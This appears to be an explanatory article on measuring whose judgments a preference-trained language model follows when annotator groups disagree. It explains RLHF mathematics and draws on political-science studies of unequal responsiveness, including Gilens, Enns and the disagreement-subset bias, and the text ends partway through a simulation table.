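# Measuring whose preferences a fine-tuned language model follows when annotator groups disagree

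## What it means for a model to follow one group rather than another

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as how blunt to be or which jokes are in bad taste. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of three methods for turning a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. The other two are imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Preference training is largely about style and taste, and tastes differ between women and men, countries, and political camps. When groups of annotators (the people who judge the answers) disagree, one model cannot give every group its preferred answer every time. Researchers can measure whose judgments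 the model follows, but the result depends on how they define "follow".

If a user asks an assistant for a slightly risky joke, two candidate answers might be a pun about helping "blind kids", in which "blind" turns out to be a verb, and a crude pun about two condoms outside a gay bar. Both jokes come from a set of 10,000 short texts that American raters scored for humour and offence. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) breaks the scores down by gender. Women gave the blind-kids joke a mean offence score of 2.2 and the gay-bar joke 0.85, while men gave them 0.17 and 2.4. Women also found the gay-bar joke funnier (2.6 against 1.3), while men found the blind-kids joke funnier (2.0 against 1.6). On both scales, women and men rank the two answers in opposite order. Whose ranking would a model trained on such judgments reproduce?

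The pair is an extreme case. Meaney and colleagues chose it to show where women and men differ, each text had only about 20 raters, and no rater compared the two jokes side by side. Milder disagreement is common. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales, and people who rated the same answer gave differing scores in 85.3 percent of cases. That figure includes one-point differences and differences between members of the same group, but men also rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, on average. Carelessness doesn't explain most disagreement. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two public datasets in which over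 30 percent of examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. A contested item is one that two annotator groups judge differently.

### From judgments to a trained model

Preference training usually starts from a model that the developer has already trained to follow instructions by imitating answers written by people. This starting point is called the base model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the next steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

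Raters see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick the better one. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The developer then fits a reward model, often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

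The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as an answer to $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns any number $z$ into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead for $y_w$ gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

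As Liu and colleagues point out, the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every answer's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. More important here, the formula has no variable for the rater. It treats women's and men's choices the same way and gives each answer a single score for both groups. If 60 percent of the pooled choices favour the gay-bar joke, a well-fitted reward model scores that joke higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, regardless of who made those choices.

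Last, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the trained model's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the base model's, and the positive number $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model.

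The penalty matters for the question of whom a model follows, because it carries the base model's leanings into the trained one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution: the best model takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers $a$ and $b$ the rescaling cancels out:

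$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\tau}$$

Suppose the base model tells the blind-kids joke four times as often as the gay-bar joke, and 60 percent of raters prefer the gay-bar joke. With $\tau = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the gay-bar joke by 1.5, and the model still tells the blind-kids joke 73 percent of the time, down from 80. With $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model tells the gay-bar joke 94 percent of the time. The raters' judgments are the same in both cases, so whether the model follows the majority or the minority depends on the developer's choice of $\tau$.

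*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which uses the same solution in reverse. The method expresses the scores through the language model's own probabilities and fits the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Proximity, responsiveness and influence

A claim that a model "follows" women or men can mean at least three things. Proximity is how close the model's answers are to the group's, whatever the cause. Responsiveness is how much the outcome changes from item to item as the group's support changes. Influence is how much the outcome would change if only the group's judgments changed.

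Responsiveness has a simple formula. Let $M_i$ be how often the model gives the first of two answers on item $i$, and $G_i$ the share of the group that favours that answer. Fit the line

$$M_i = \alpha + \beta\, G_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained on item $i$. The slope $\beta$ is the responsiveness. The constant $\alpha$ raises or lowers the model's answers across the board, so a model can have a slope of exactly 1 and sit twenty points away from the group on every item.

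Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, makes the same point about governments, using "congruence" to mean proximity. For example, citizens might want a minimum wage of 10 dollars, then change their minds and want 11. If the wage is already 11 dollars, a government that leaves it there is unresponsive but ends up congruent, while one that raises it by a dollar is responsive but ends up a dollar too high. In 4,192 votes by American state legislators, Matsusaka found that responsiveness did not reliably predict congruence.

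Neither measure captures a group's influence on the model. In an invented example, a developer collects judgments only from men on three contested items, each with two answers. The base model gives the first answer twice as often as the second on every item, and $\tau = 1$. By the odds formula above, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer are twice the men's odds.

| Item | Men who favour the first answer | Women who favour the first answer | Trained model gives the first answer |
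|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% | 57% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The model's figure is within about two points of women's support on every item and 13 to 17 points from men's. On item 2, where the two majorities disagree, the model matches the women's majority. Women's support is always 15 points above men's, so the slope is 1.04 for both groups and responsiveness cannot distinguish them. But the training used none of the women's judgments, so reversing them all would leave the model unchanged. Raising men's support on item 2 from 40 to 60 percent would raise the model's figure from 57 to 75.

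The model gave the answers women preferred on items 2 and 3, but for different reasons. On item 2, the base model's lean towards the first answer outweighed men's mild preference for the second. On item 3, the base model leaned towards the first answer, and most women got the second answer they wanted only because men wanted it too, and more strongly. Item 3 is a case of coincidental agreement, in which a group gets what it wants only because a group with influence wants the same thing. Such agreement lasts as long as the two groups' preferences match.

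### What annotators are for

Whether a developer should be troubled that a model follows one group rather than another depends on why the developer asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three views of the annotators' role, which developers seldom state and often mix.

On the extension view, annotators stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 model InstructGPT in these terms, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences". When choosing annotators, they used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off. If men happen to share the designers' sense of humour, a model that follows men is working as intended. Coyne considers worries about group representation "simply misplaced" on this view, which instead requires checking for agreement with the designers.

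The evidence view treats annotators as sources of information, so how a model should use their ratings depends on what the information is about. Some questions, such as the right dose of a drug, have a correct answer whatever anyone thinks. People who know more should then have more influence, and a group that knows less has no complaint if the answers are right. Other questions, among which Coyne includes offensiveness, concern what a community believes or feels. A model should then reflect the community's actual spread of opinion, so a yes-or-no majority label discards what the developer set out to measure. Coincidental agreement does no harm in itself on this view. If the model matches what women find offensive, it matters little that only men supplied the ratings, at least until opinions change. The jokes fit this view rather well, because for the general-offence question that Meaney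 and colleagues analysed, annotators judged, in part, whether a text would offend a large number of people. Women and men were therefore giving conflicting reports about the same public.

On the authority view, annotators' judgments count because the annotators are a representative sample of the public, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". Coyne finds this view in jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a practitioner set which groups decide and in what proportion, and recommends the view for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. On this view, a group needs influence over the answers, and the women in the three-item example had no vote even though the answers were close to their own. Authority does not entitle each group to win half the contested items. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way to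 settle disagreements. It is easier to defend when the losers have other chances to be in the majority, so a group that loses on every contested item has a stronger grievance than one that loses on most of them.

Some items fit more than one category. The request for a joke involves both offence, on which Coyne would consult the community, and style, on which Coyne gives the designers more say because the product is theirs. Coyne proposes having annotators judge such qualities separately and training on each in the way that suits it. Many instructions also leave the annotator's role unclear. Told only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one rater may report a personal reaction while another guesses at company policy. If women and men interpret the task differently, some of the gap between their ratings will come from that and not from a difference in taste.

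### The same problem in legislatures

Political scientists faced the same difficulty when they studied how laws respond to the preferences of different income groups, because those preferences also overlap. They too measured responsiveness as a slope, relating public support for a policy to its chance of becoming law. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) uses polls on 1,779 proposed American policies, in which the support of affluent people correlates at 0.84 with that of poor people and at 0.94 with that of people on middle incomes (1 would be a perfect match). A government that followed only the affluent would therefore pass many laws that the other groups also liked, and an observer could not tell from the laws alone whether it followed one group or all three. A developer can test a group's influence on a model by retraining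 it with different raters, an experiment that is impossible with a legislature and its electorate. But most outsiders see only the finished model and have to infer influence from its answers, as the political scientists did from laws.

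## How political scientists measured whose preferences legislatures follow

Political scientists have made that inference in two ways. Larry Bartels compared senators to see whether those from more conservative states voted more conservatively, and which constituents' conservatism accounted for the difference. Martin Gilens compared proposed policies to see whether the ones a group liked better were more likely to become law. Both found that American politics followed the preferences of affluent people much more closely than those of poor people. Both had to separate the preferences of groups that mostly want the same things, and critics have argued ever since about whether their methods can do that.

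### Senators' votes and their constituents' opinions

Bartels (2005), in *Economic Inequality and Political Representation*, used a survey of 9,253 Americans conducted in the weeks after the elections of 1988, 1990 and 1992. It had at least 150 respondents in every state, whereas most national polls reach only a handful of people in small states. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, which Bartels converted to run from −1 to +1. Bartels measured senators' positions with a standard score that summarises all the votes a member casts in a two-year Congress, from −1 for the most liberal senator to +1 for the most conservative.

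Earlier studies had related such scores to the average opinion in each state, which assumes that every constituent counts equally. Bartels split the average into three parts, for families with incomes below $20,000, from $20,000 to $40,000, and above $40,000:

$$Y_k = \alpha + \beta_L\, s_{Lk}\bar{X}_{Lk} + \beta_M\, s_{Mk}\bar{X}_{Mk} + \beta_H\, s_{Hk}\bar{X}_{Hk} + \gamma Z_k + e_k$$

Here $Y_k$ is the voting score of senator $k$, $\bar{X}_{Lk}$ is the average opinion of low-income respondents in that senator's state, and $s_{Lk}$ is their share of the state's sample. The subscripts $M$ and $H$ mark the middle- and high-income groups. $Z_k$ records the senator's party, because Republicans and Democrats vote very differently even when they represent the same state. Multiplying each average by the group's share makes the three slopes comparable per person. If the slopes were equal, the three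 opinion terms would reduce to the ordinary state average multiplied by that common slope.

Constituents in the top third of incomes had about 50 percent more weight than those in the middle third, and constituents in the bottom third had none. These slopes measure responsiveness, which could arise because affluent constituents influence senators, because voters keep like-minded senators in office, or because senators and affluent constituents have similar backgrounds. Bartels did not claim that senators were consciously obeying the affluent.

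The data were also thin. The average state had 185 respondents, fewer than 60 of them in the high-income group, and the states' average opinions all lay between about 0.01 and 0.33 on a scale two points long. Bhatti and Erikson repeated the Senate analysis in 2011 with much larger samples and, according to Enns, found no evidence that senators responded differently to different income groups, which is weaker than showing that they responded equally. In their systematic review of this research, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard attribute the failed replication to how closely the groups' opinions move together from state to state, which makes it hard to estimate a separate slope for each group, whatever the sample size.

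### Policies as the unit of analysis

Gilens's data have one row per policy, with columns for each group's support and for the outcome. A language model's answers to a list of prompts have the same form.

*Preference Gaps and Inequality in Representation* describes how Gilens built his list of policy questions. He searched two archives of poll questions for the word "oppose" and sifted the results by hand for questions on whether people favoured a specific federal policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Haiti. He left out policies that would have needed a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court ruling. No one can draw a random sample of all the laws a country might pass, so the list reflects what pollsters between 1981 and 2002 thought worth asking about. Excluding policies that the government adopted only in part, the list contained 1,779 questions.

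The polls grouped incomes into different brackets, so Gilens had to estimate support at common income percentiles. He scored each bracket by the percentile at its midpoint in that poll's income distribution. If the lowest bracket held 10 percent of respondents and the next held 30 percent, their scores were 5 and 25. For each question, he then fitted a curve relating support to this score and its square, and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he checked the procedure on 451 questions with identical brackets and found that the estimates differed from the observed shares by about two percentage points on average.

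Researchers in this debate call these three percentiles "poor", "middle" and "affluent". The last label can mislead, because a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Millionaires and billionaires may have a great deal of influence, but these data can't measure it.

Gilens next recorded whether each change happened within four years of the poll. About a third did. Then he fitted this curve for one income group at a time:

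$$\ln\frac{A_i}{1-A_i} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{G_i}{1-G_i}$$

$A_i$ is the chance that the government adopts policy $i$, and $G_i$ is the share of the group that favours it. The slope $\beta$ is again the group's responsiveness, now on the log-odds scale, which keeps predicted chances between 0 and 100 percent.

Across all 1,779 policies, the slope was 0.31 for the 10th income percentile, 0.37 for the 50th and 0.49 for the 90th. When support among the poor goes from 20 to 80 percent, the predicted chance of adoption rises from 23 to 41 percent. The same increase among the affluent raises it from 17 to 45 percent. Even among the 240 proposals that at least 80 percent of all respondents favoured, fewer than half became policy.

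These figures showed an advantage for the affluent, but not an overwhelming one, and Gilens believed the figures understated it. Support among the affluent correlated at 0.84 with support among the poor and at 0.94 with support in the middle, so a group without influence could have a sizable slope just because it agreed with a group that had influence. Gilens therefore sorted the policies by the size of the preference gap. If the slope for the poor came from their agreement with the affluent, it should shrink as the two groups' preferences moved apart, while the slope for the affluent should stay about the same.

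| Gap between poor and affluent | Policies | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 600 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 to 10 points | 456 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Over 10 points | 723 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

On the 723 policies where the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 points, the slope for the poor was indistinguishable from zero. On the 322 policies where the middle and the affluent differed by more than 10 points, the slope was −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. On 192 policies, the poor and the middle were within 5 points of each other and both were at least 10 points from the affluent. The slopes there were still only 0.03 for the poor and 0.06 for the middle, compared with 0.54 for the affluent. Gilens concluded that when Americans disagree along lines of income, policy follows the affluent alone. Many researchers adopted the disagreement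 subset as their standard tool, though Enns has since shown that it can lead to false conclusions.

### Several groups in one regression

Each slope in that table comes from a regression that includes only one group's support. The obvious alternative is to keep all the policies and include every group's support in the same regression. Each slope then describes how the outcome changes when one group's support changes and the others' stays the same, which seems much closer to measuring influence.

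When Gilens tried this with the raw data, the slopes on an ordinary linear scale were −0.21 for the poor, −0.33 for the middle and 1.01 for the affluent. Taken literally, support from the middle class made a policy less likely to pass, though neither negative slope was distinguishable from zero. Gilens attributed this to measurement errors that the groups share. Slanted question wording, for example, raises or lowers everyone's measured support together, so the groups look more alike than they are, and the regression exaggerates the remaining difference.

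Gilens's correction used 387 questions that asked about the same policies in the same years in different words. If one wording inflates support among both rich and poor, their answers will match more closely within that wording than across wordings, and the excess is error. By this estimate, error accounted for 19 percent of the covariance (the extent to which two measures vary together) between the poor and the affluent, and 17 percent of that between the middle and the affluent. With the error removed, the slopes were −0.10 for the poor, 0.08 for the middle and 0.51 for the affluent, and those for the poor and the middle were still indistinguishable from zero. Gilens's conclusion held, although the correction halved the slope for the affluent and changed the sign of the slope for the middle.

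Gilens and Page (2014) extended the joint regression to test rival theories of who governs America. They dropped the poor, treated the 50th percentile as the average citizen and the 90th as the economic elite, and added organised interest groups:

$$P_i = \alpha + \beta_{50}\, G_{50,i} + \beta_{90}\, G_{90,i} + \beta_I\, I_i + e_i$$

$P_i$ is 1 if the policy passed and 0 if it did not, and $I_i$ is the balance of interest groups for and against it. They too corrected for shared measurement error, which lowered the correlation between middle-income and affluent preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. Bashir (2015), who reproduced the analysis to criticise it, notes that average citizens' preferences, affluent preferences and interest-group balance each had a clear positive slope when entered alone. When all three were included, the slopes for the affluent and the interest groups remained clearly positive,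 but the slope for average citizens fell to nearly zero. Newspapers and television programmes began to ask whether the United States was an oligarchy.

Bashir used simulations to argue that such a regression could find no influence for the middle even if the middle were just as influential as the affluent, because the two groups' preferences are so hard to separate. Gilens replied that the criticism was misplaced. A related objection, which Elkjær and Klitgaard credit to the political scientist James Stimson, is that polls may measure some groups better than others. People with higher incomes tend to know more about politics, so their answers may contain less random error. Suppose that the middle and the affluent wanted exactly the same things, that the government responded to both equally, and that the polls' errors were independent but typically twice as large for the middle. The regression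 would give the affluent a slope four times the middle's, because it weights each measure by the inverse of its error variance. The correction for shared errors would not fix this, because these errors are not shared between the groups. A study of a language model would have the same problem if its annotator groups differed in size or in how carefully they annotated.

### Counting who wins

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien tried to avoid the problem by not using regression. They took Gilens's 1,779 policies, kept those on which most middle-income people and most affluent people were on opposite sides, and counted how often each side got its way.

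The two majorities disagreed on only 185 policies and agreed on the other 1,594, about 90 percent. The affluent won 98 of the disagreements (53 percent) and the middle class won 87 (47 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 101 disagreements with a gap of at least 10 points, the affluent won 56. The count from all 185 cases is imprecise and would fit a true share for the affluent of anywhere from about 46 to 60 percent, but it doesn't fit the claim that the middle class always loses.

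A group can win, though, either by favouring a change that happens or by opposing one that doesn't. Most proposals fail, so it is easier to win by opposing change, and 67 of the middle's 87 wins came that way. Comparing adoption rates gives a less even result. Policies that the affluent favoured and the middle opposed passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for policies that the middle favoured and the affluent opposed.

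A count of wins can hide how much a group's success depends on policies failing to pass. Branham and colleagues report how many policies passed under each combination of support, and adding up their figures gives 312 policies on which majorities of the poor and the affluent disagreed. The poor won 46 percent of them, almost the same share as the middle won in its own disagreements with the affluent. Yet policies that the poor favoured and the affluent opposed passed only 19 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when the positions were reversed. The poor opposed the change in 188 of the 312 cases, and most of their wins came when such a policy failed to pass. Similarly, an annotator group that shares a base model's leanings can win contested items when fine-tuning leaves those leanings unchanged.

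The regressions show the affluent dominating when the count of wins doesn't, mostly because of policies that both majorities favoured or both opposed, but to different degrees. Branham and colleagues reran Gilens and Page's model separately on the policies where the two majorities agreed and on the 185 where they disagreed. The first set reproduced the dominance of the affluent. On the second, they could not tell whether either group's preferences mattered. When both majorities were in favour, 44 percent of policies passed if the affluent were keener and 35 percent if the middle was. When both were opposed, 17 percent passed if the affluent were more strongly against and 28 percent if the middle was. These differences are real, and a method that looks only at which side of 50 percent a group falls on discards them. But they fall far short of showing that the rich overrule everyone else, as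 the popular version of the finding claims.

### The 2015 exchange on coincidental agreement

Peter Enns asked why people in the middle of the income distribution don't remove politicians who ignore them, even though they have the votes to do so. His answer, published in 2015, was that policy usually matches their preferences about as well as it matches those of the affluent. Gilens had allowed for this where the two groups' levels of support were within 10 points of each other. Enns argued that it also held for larger gaps, because the groups tend to rank policies in the same order.

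Suppose 70 percent of the middle and 55 percent of the affluent favour a family leave law, while 50 percent of the middle and 35 percent of the affluent favour a new tariff. Both policies have a gap of 15 points, so both belong in the disagreement subset. If the government follows only the affluent, at the rate Gilens estimated for policies on which they differ from the middle, the leave law has a 32 percent chance of passing and the tariff 24 percent. If it follows only the middle at the same rate, the chances are 39 and 30 percent. Switching groups changes each policy's chances by only six or seven points, and the leave law remains more likely to pass than the tariff. Enns found that in Gilens's data, support among the two groups still correlated at 0.68 on the policies with gaps above 10 points.

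Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that he did not dispute Enns's main premises. He had said repeatedly that income groups often agree, and that a group's influence over policy is different from the match between policy and its wishes. He and Page had described ordinary citizens who get what they want as "more or less coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Gilens called such luck a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy" (quoted in Elkjær and Klitgaard). His strongest point was that it is no substitute for influence, because it lasts only while the groups agree.

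Gilens also denied that the middle class and the affluent agreed often enough to keep the middle class content. He calculated that when the two groups disagreed, the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied that this comparison rested on about 5 percent of the policies, and that giving the middle class the same success rate as the affluent would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

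Much of the disagreement was over which quantity matters. Enns mostly defended a claim about proximity, or how close policy is to what a group wants, and the data support it fairly well for the middle class. Gilens made a claim about influence, or how much a group's preferences affect policy. His claim would be more serious if true, but testing it requires methods that can separate two nearly identical sets of preferences. Developers also have to choose which quantity to measure in a model. Proximity is the right one on Coyne's evidence view of annotation, which treats ratings as information about what people think, but influence is the right one on the authority view, which holds that annotators have a right to a say.

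### How far the answer depends on the design

Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates of responsiveness from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2020. About two-thirds of the comparisons between rich and poor showed greater responsiveness to the rich, 12 percent showed greater responsiveness to the poor, 5 percent showed rough equality, and the rest were ambiguous. The most common single result, in 32 percent of comparisons, was a positive slope for the rich and a negative one for the poor, which would suggest that governments acted against the wishes of the poor. This is hard to believe because the two groups mostly want the same things.

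The choice of regression accounted for nearly all of it. The estimated probability of this extreme result was 8 percent when researchers gave each income group its own regression and 59 percent when they put several groups into one. For the rich and the middle class, the difference was smaller, 9 percent versus 15. Studies that kept only policies on which income groups' preferences diverged also tended to report more inequality.

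A joint regression might reveal unequal influence that separate regressions miss, so none of this settles which design is right. Elkjær and Klitgaard proposed a test based on other research, which suggests that poorer people have more influence in Europe's welfare states than in the United States. If joint regressions were picking up real influence, the choice of regression should matter less in those states. It mattered just as much, which they took as a sign that the extreme results may be statistical artefacts, though they didn't claim to have proved it. However, the test assumes that poorer people do have more influence in Europe, and the European studies were partly trying to find out whether that is true.

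Researchers who applied Gilens's approach in Germany and the Netherlands got results very similar to his. Across all studies outside the United States, the extreme result appeared in about 7 of 10 comparisons between rich and poor, compared with 3 of 10 in American studies, even though most of these countries have stronger unions, higher turnout and less private money in politics. Elkjær and Klitgaard suspect this is partly because the non-American studies rely more on joint regressions. They advise researchers to estimate each group separately first, add a joint regression only where the data allow it, and look at cases where groups want opposite things, as Branham and colleagues did.

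The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of regression. In a 2020 study described in the review, Elkjær and Iversen compared social spending with preferences for redistribution in 21 democracies. Short-term changes in spending appeared to follow the preferences of the rich, while the long-run level appeared to follow those of the middle class. Their simulations showed that both patterns could occur in a country where the middle class decides if the rich are better informed, because their stated wishes for more or less spending would then track the next change more closely. Researchers studying a language model must similarly choose between measuring its final answers and measuring how preference training changed the base model's answers.

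## Why keeping only the disagreements can mislead

Gilens kept only the disagreements so that he would not mistake coincidental agreement for influence, but this filter can also hide real influence. A commenter showed this with four items in a comment on Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”*, a blog post in which the statistician Andrew Gelman questions Enns about his reanalysis of Gilens's data. The table gives each group's support and how often the outcome happens, both as percentages.

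| Item | Support in group A | Support in group B | Outcome if both groups count equally | Outcome if only B counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Only items 2 and 3 are contested. If both groups count equally, the outcome is 50 percent on both items, so the slope is zero for both groups. An analyst who looked only at these two items would conclude that neither group mattered, although each has half the say. If only B counts, the outcome falls from 70 to 30 percent as A's support rises from 30 to 70, so the slope for A is −1. The analyst would conclude that the outcome moves against A's wishes, when A has no effect on it.

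Keeping all four items leads to errors in the other direction. With equal weights, each group's slope is 0.69, though its true weight is 0.5. If only B counts, A's slope is 0.38, though its true weight is zero.

A short formula covers all these cases. Suppose the outcome on item $i$ is a weighted average of the two groups' support, $M_i = wA_i + (1-w)B_i$, where $w$ is A's weight. An analyst who relates the outcome to A's support and leaves B out gets the slope

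$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = w + (1-w)\,b, \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

Here $b$ is the average number of points B's support rises when A's rises by one. If both groups' support varies equally from item to item, $b$ is the correlation $\rho$ between them, and the slope is $w + (1-w)\rho$. Unless A has all the weight, this equals $w$ only when $\rho$ is zero. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.38 across all four items and −1 across the two contested ones. Dropping the agreements changes $\rho$ but does not necessarily make it zero.

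The commenter suspected that equal influence would generally show up as zero influence for everyone, but by the formula that happens only when $\rho$ is −1. In Gilens's disagreement subset, the 723 policies on which poor and affluent people differed by more than 10 points, the correlation was still 0.60. With that correlation, the slope for the poor should be about 60 percent of the slope for the affluent even if the government ignored the poor. Gilens's slope for the affluent was 0.46, so the slope for the poor should have been roughly 0.28 if they had no influence. He found 0.02, so something else must have lowered it.

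### How a false zero arises

Enns attributes the low figure to a combination of three features of the data, one of which is truncation. If support for a policy is more than 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, support among the poor must be below 90 percent. If it is more than 10 points higher among the poor, their support must be above 10 percent. Support among the poor therefore tends to be low for the policies that the affluent like more and high for the policies that the poor like more.

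Second, the two sets differ in size, because the affluent were more often the keener group. Third, at the same level of support among the poor, policies that the affluent favoured more were likelier to pass (a group intercept). Enns estimates that their odds of adoption were about three times as high.

The chances below, from the model Enns fitted to the 723 policies, show how these features combine at two levels of support.

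| | 30% of the poor in favour | 60% of the poor in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent favour it more than the poor do | 38% chance of adoption | 48% |
| Affluent favour it less than the poor do | 16% | 22% |

In both rows, a policy is more likely to pass when more poor people support it. But the disagreement subset has relatively many policies like those in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Between those two cells, the chance of passing falls from 38 percent to 22 percent, as if support from the poor made a policy less likely to pass. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in each part of a dataset weakens, disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

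The same features make the slope steeper for the affluent. When the affluent favour a policy more than the poor do, their support for it tends to be high, and the policy is also more likely to pass. Pooling the two sets therefore adds the group intercept to the affluent's slope and subtracts it from the poor's.

Enns found the same pattern in research on women and men. Kopkin and Roberts reported in 2023 that women's preferences had essentially no relationship with policy in the United States, and Mathisen reported in 2024 that the relationship was negative. Both studies used Gilens's data and kept only policies on which women's and men's support differed, by at least 8 points in one study and more than 10 in the other. In Mathisen's subset, women's support reached 93.7 percent on the policies women liked more, but only 70.6 percent on those men liked more. Within each set, policies were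 more likely to pass when more women supported them. But at any given level of women's support, the policies men liked more were more likely to pass, so combining the sets made the relationship negative.

### The simulations and the two repairs

To check that these features could produce Gilens's result, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which preferences had the same averages, ranges and correlations as the real ones. Enns gave poor and affluent people the same slope, 0.164, and added the group intercept for policies that the affluent favoured more. Enns then analysed each dataset as Gilens had. The median estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. In 95 percent of the datasets, the estimate for the poor was between −0.19 and 0.17. Gilens's method would therefore produce numbers like his if the two slopes were equal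 and the group intercept were real, though the simulation cannot show that the real slopes were equal.

Enns then tried two corrections on the real policies. The first, coarsened exact matching, sorts policies into bands by one group's level of support. In each band, it keeps equal numbers of policies that the affluent favoured more than the other group did and policies they favoured less, and drops the surplus at random. Enns repeated the random step 1,000 times. The matching stops the group intercept from varying with the level of support, but doesn't remove it. The remaining policies still have gaps of more than 10 points, and the correlation between poor and affluent hardly changes, at 0.59.

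The second repair keeps every policy in the subset and adds the group intercept to the regression:

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{G_i}{1-G_i} + \delta D_i$$

$P_i$ is the policy's chance of adoption, $G_i$ is again one group's support, and $D_i$ is 1 if the affluent favour the policy more than the other group does and 0 if they favour it less. The coefficient $\delta$ is the group intercept.

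| Group, and the group it differs from | Disagreement subset as it stands | With the group intercept | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, from affluent | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Affluent, from poor | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Middle, from affluent | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Affluent, from middle | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Women, from men | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Men, from women | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
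| Independents, from Republicans | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Republicans, from independents | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The slopes come from the article and its supplement, where Enns reports the figures for the middle, for gender and for party. The slopes for women and men use Kopkin and Roberts's data. In every pair, both repairs raise the slope of the group that seemed to have little or no influence. In Mathisen's data, where the slopes are on a linear scale, the slope for women rises from −0.22 to 0.38 with the group intercept.

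Some of the repaired estimates are imprecise. With the group intercept, the interval for the middle's slope runs from −0.08 to 0.59, so Enns cannot rule out zero. Matching discards about half of the 322 policies in that comparison and gives a slope of 0.66, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.06. For women in Mathisen's data, only 138 policies remain after matching, and the slope of 0.21 is indistinguishable from zero. The two repairs also give different sizes for some slopes, but they are much more consistent in showing that the original zeros depend on how the data are arranged.

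### The opposite error after the repair

Enns ran further simulations to show that the repaired slopes aren't evidence that American policy responds to everyone. He kept the real correlations and the group intercept but varied who had influence: both groups equally, only the affluent, or only the poor. Then he applied each repair.

| True slopes | Poor, after matching | Affluent, after matching | Poor, with group intercept | Affluent, with group intercept |
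|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 for each group | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
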